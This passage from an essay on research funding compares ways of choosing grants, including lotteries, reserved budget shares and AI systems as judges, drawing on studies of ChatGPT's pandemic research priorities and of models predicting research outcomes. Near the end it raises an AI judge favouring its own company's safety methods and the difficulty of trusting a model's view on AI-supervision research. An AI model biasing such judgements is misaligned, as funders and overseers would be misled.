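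The danger is greater for projects that could do harm. If each recommender has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking a harmful project excellent, the chance that at least one will do so is 47% with six recommenders and 72% with twelve. The 2021 procedure barely distinguished recommenders who thought a grant would achieve little from those who thought it would be dangerous. Letting recommenders enter negative values would record the difference, but they could also claim harm to block work they merely disliked.

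Lotteries give unpopular projects a chance even when no reviewer champions them. A funder could reject the clearly poor proposals, fund the clearly excellent ones and draw lots among the rest. This has little downside when scores can't reliably separate the proposals in the middle. In the simulated repeats of the Volkswagen Foundation's distributed review, for example, only about half of the winners won again. A proposal with an even chance in each draw would win at least once in three rounds 87.5% of the time. Without the lottery, the same reviewers might narrowly reject it in all three rounds because of a shared prejudice.

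Winners and losers of a draw differ only by luck, so if both groups are large enough, the funder can also compare them later to see what the money achieved. But a lottery can't help a proposal that never reaches the middle group. If every reviewer thinks a neglected problem is absurd, they will reject any proposal about it before the draw.

A reserved share avoids that obstacle by setting money aside for certain subjects. A funder might keep 10% of its budget for problems with fewer than 20 researchers, a number it could count. This would keep some people working on unpopular methods and so produce the evidence needed to judge them. But applicants would have a reason to give a crowded problem a new name. The funder would also need to compare projects within the reserve, or it could end up paying for the best of several poor ideas.

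SFF's 2025 round shows that a separate panel does not guarantee money for its subject. SFF expected the Freedom track to direct $2 million to $4 million, but the track's three recommenders directed $13.99 million. Applications that targeted only freedom received $1.11 million from the whole round, because recommenders often supported projects outside their own track. For 2026, Granted AI, a grant-listing site, describes separate theme rounds of $2 million to $4 million, each with its own specialist recommenders. These rounds are meant partly to help applicants who found no support in earlier ones.

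### AI systems as judges

AI systems could read far more applications than a recommender who has 20 seconds for each. An early comparison between AI and human judges came from the pandemic exercise that used the CHNRI method. In *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness*, Song, Adeloye and colleagues (2024) had 42 experts score 163 research ideas. They then asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to list the greatest research priorities in order, and it listed 14.

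| Subject | ChatGPT's rank | Rank of related ideas in the experts' top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | 1 | 1 |
| Surveillance | 3 | 3 |
| International coordination | 8 | 2 |
| Supply chains | 9 | 4, 8, 14 and 19 |
| Vulnerable groups | 10 | 6, 9, 11, 12 and 16 |
| Economic and social effects | 14 | None |

Song and colleagues saw striking similarities and clear differences between ChatGPT's priorities and the experts'. Some of the matches are loose, however. ChatGPT's first priority was to develop vaccines and speed up their approval, while the experts' was to help poorer countries produce vaccines and medicines. A funder would support quite different projects depending on which list it followed. ChatGPT's headings were also so broad that almost any expert list would have overlapped with them.

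The model answered only once, so the comparison can't show whether it would have given the same order again. It had information only up to September 2021, whereas the experts could draw on the later years of the pandemic. Song and colleagues concluded that the model's priorities were more theoretical than the experts', which were closer to recent practical experience. The study compared one opinion with another, so even a perfect match would not have shown that either list was right.

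Other researchers have tested AI systems against measured results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of two research ideas, such as two ways of getting around a chatbot's safety training, would score better on standard tests. They trained it on 6,000 pairs of ideas from published papers and tested it on 1,585 pairs published after the original model's training data ended. It was right 77% of the time. On pairs about language processing, it scored 64.4%, compared with 48.9% for human experts. Neither the experts nor powerful models without this training did better than chance.

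No such test results exist for AI safety priorities. Wen and colleagues could train their model because they had 6,000 pairs with known winners, but nobody could assemble similar pairs of safety problems and say which problem in each had deserved the money. A model trained on experts' rankings would learn to reproduce their opinions, and one trained on citations would learn to predict popularity. Choosing the better of two ways to attack a chatbot also doesn't require knowing whether such attacks are a more important problem than a flaw in AI supervisors.

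A model that predicts test results could still help with part of the decision. A funder could use it to predict which of two methods for a neglected problem is more likely to work, then pay for a cheap experiment on that method. The result would give some evidence about tractability, and people could judge importance separately.

Copies of a model share many of their errors, so a funder that asks a thousand copies for their views would not get a thousand independent judgements. If any two copies' errors have a correlation of 0.9, even a million copies provide only about as much information as 1.1 independent judges. Models from different companies may be more independent, though they are trained on much of the same text.

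Using AI judges also creates a conflict of interest when an AI company's model assesses that company's own safety methods. Removing company names and changing the order of the options would show whether the model favours a familiar name or the first item on the list. A model's recommendation on funding for research into supervising AI systems is harder to check, because that research is meant to establish whether such judgements can be trusted.
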